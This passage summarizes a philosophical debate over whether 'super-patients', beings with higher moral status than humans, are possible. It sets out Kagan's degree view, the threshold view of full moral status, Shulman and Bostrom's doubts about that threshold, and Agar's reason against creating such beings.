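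Whether super-patients are possible is a separate dispute. Shelly Kagan, whom Shulman and Bostrom cite, argues that moral status depends on psychological capacities that come in degrees. On this view, a person's interests count for more than a mouse's partly because a person can plan, reflect and form complex relationships. A mind that did these things much better than we do could then have a higher moral status than ours, just as ours is higher than a mouse's.

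Opponents say that humans have "full moral status", which nothing can exceed. They can defend this by treating status as a threshold, like the voting age. A forty-year-old gets the same single vote as an eighteen-year-old. The threshold view also explains why a brilliant person's pain doesn't count for more than anyone else's, which Kagan's view has to explain in some other way. But its defenders must explain why the threshold lies at or below the human level and why there is no higher one. Shulman and Bostrom find it a little suspicious to claim, without further argument, that minds of just our size are the best at producing moral status.

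If super-patients are possible, we may have a reason not to make them. Nicholas Agar argued in 2010 that we have at least a human-relative reason to oppose creating beings with greater moral status, power and capacity for well-being than we have, because their claims could outweigh ours.
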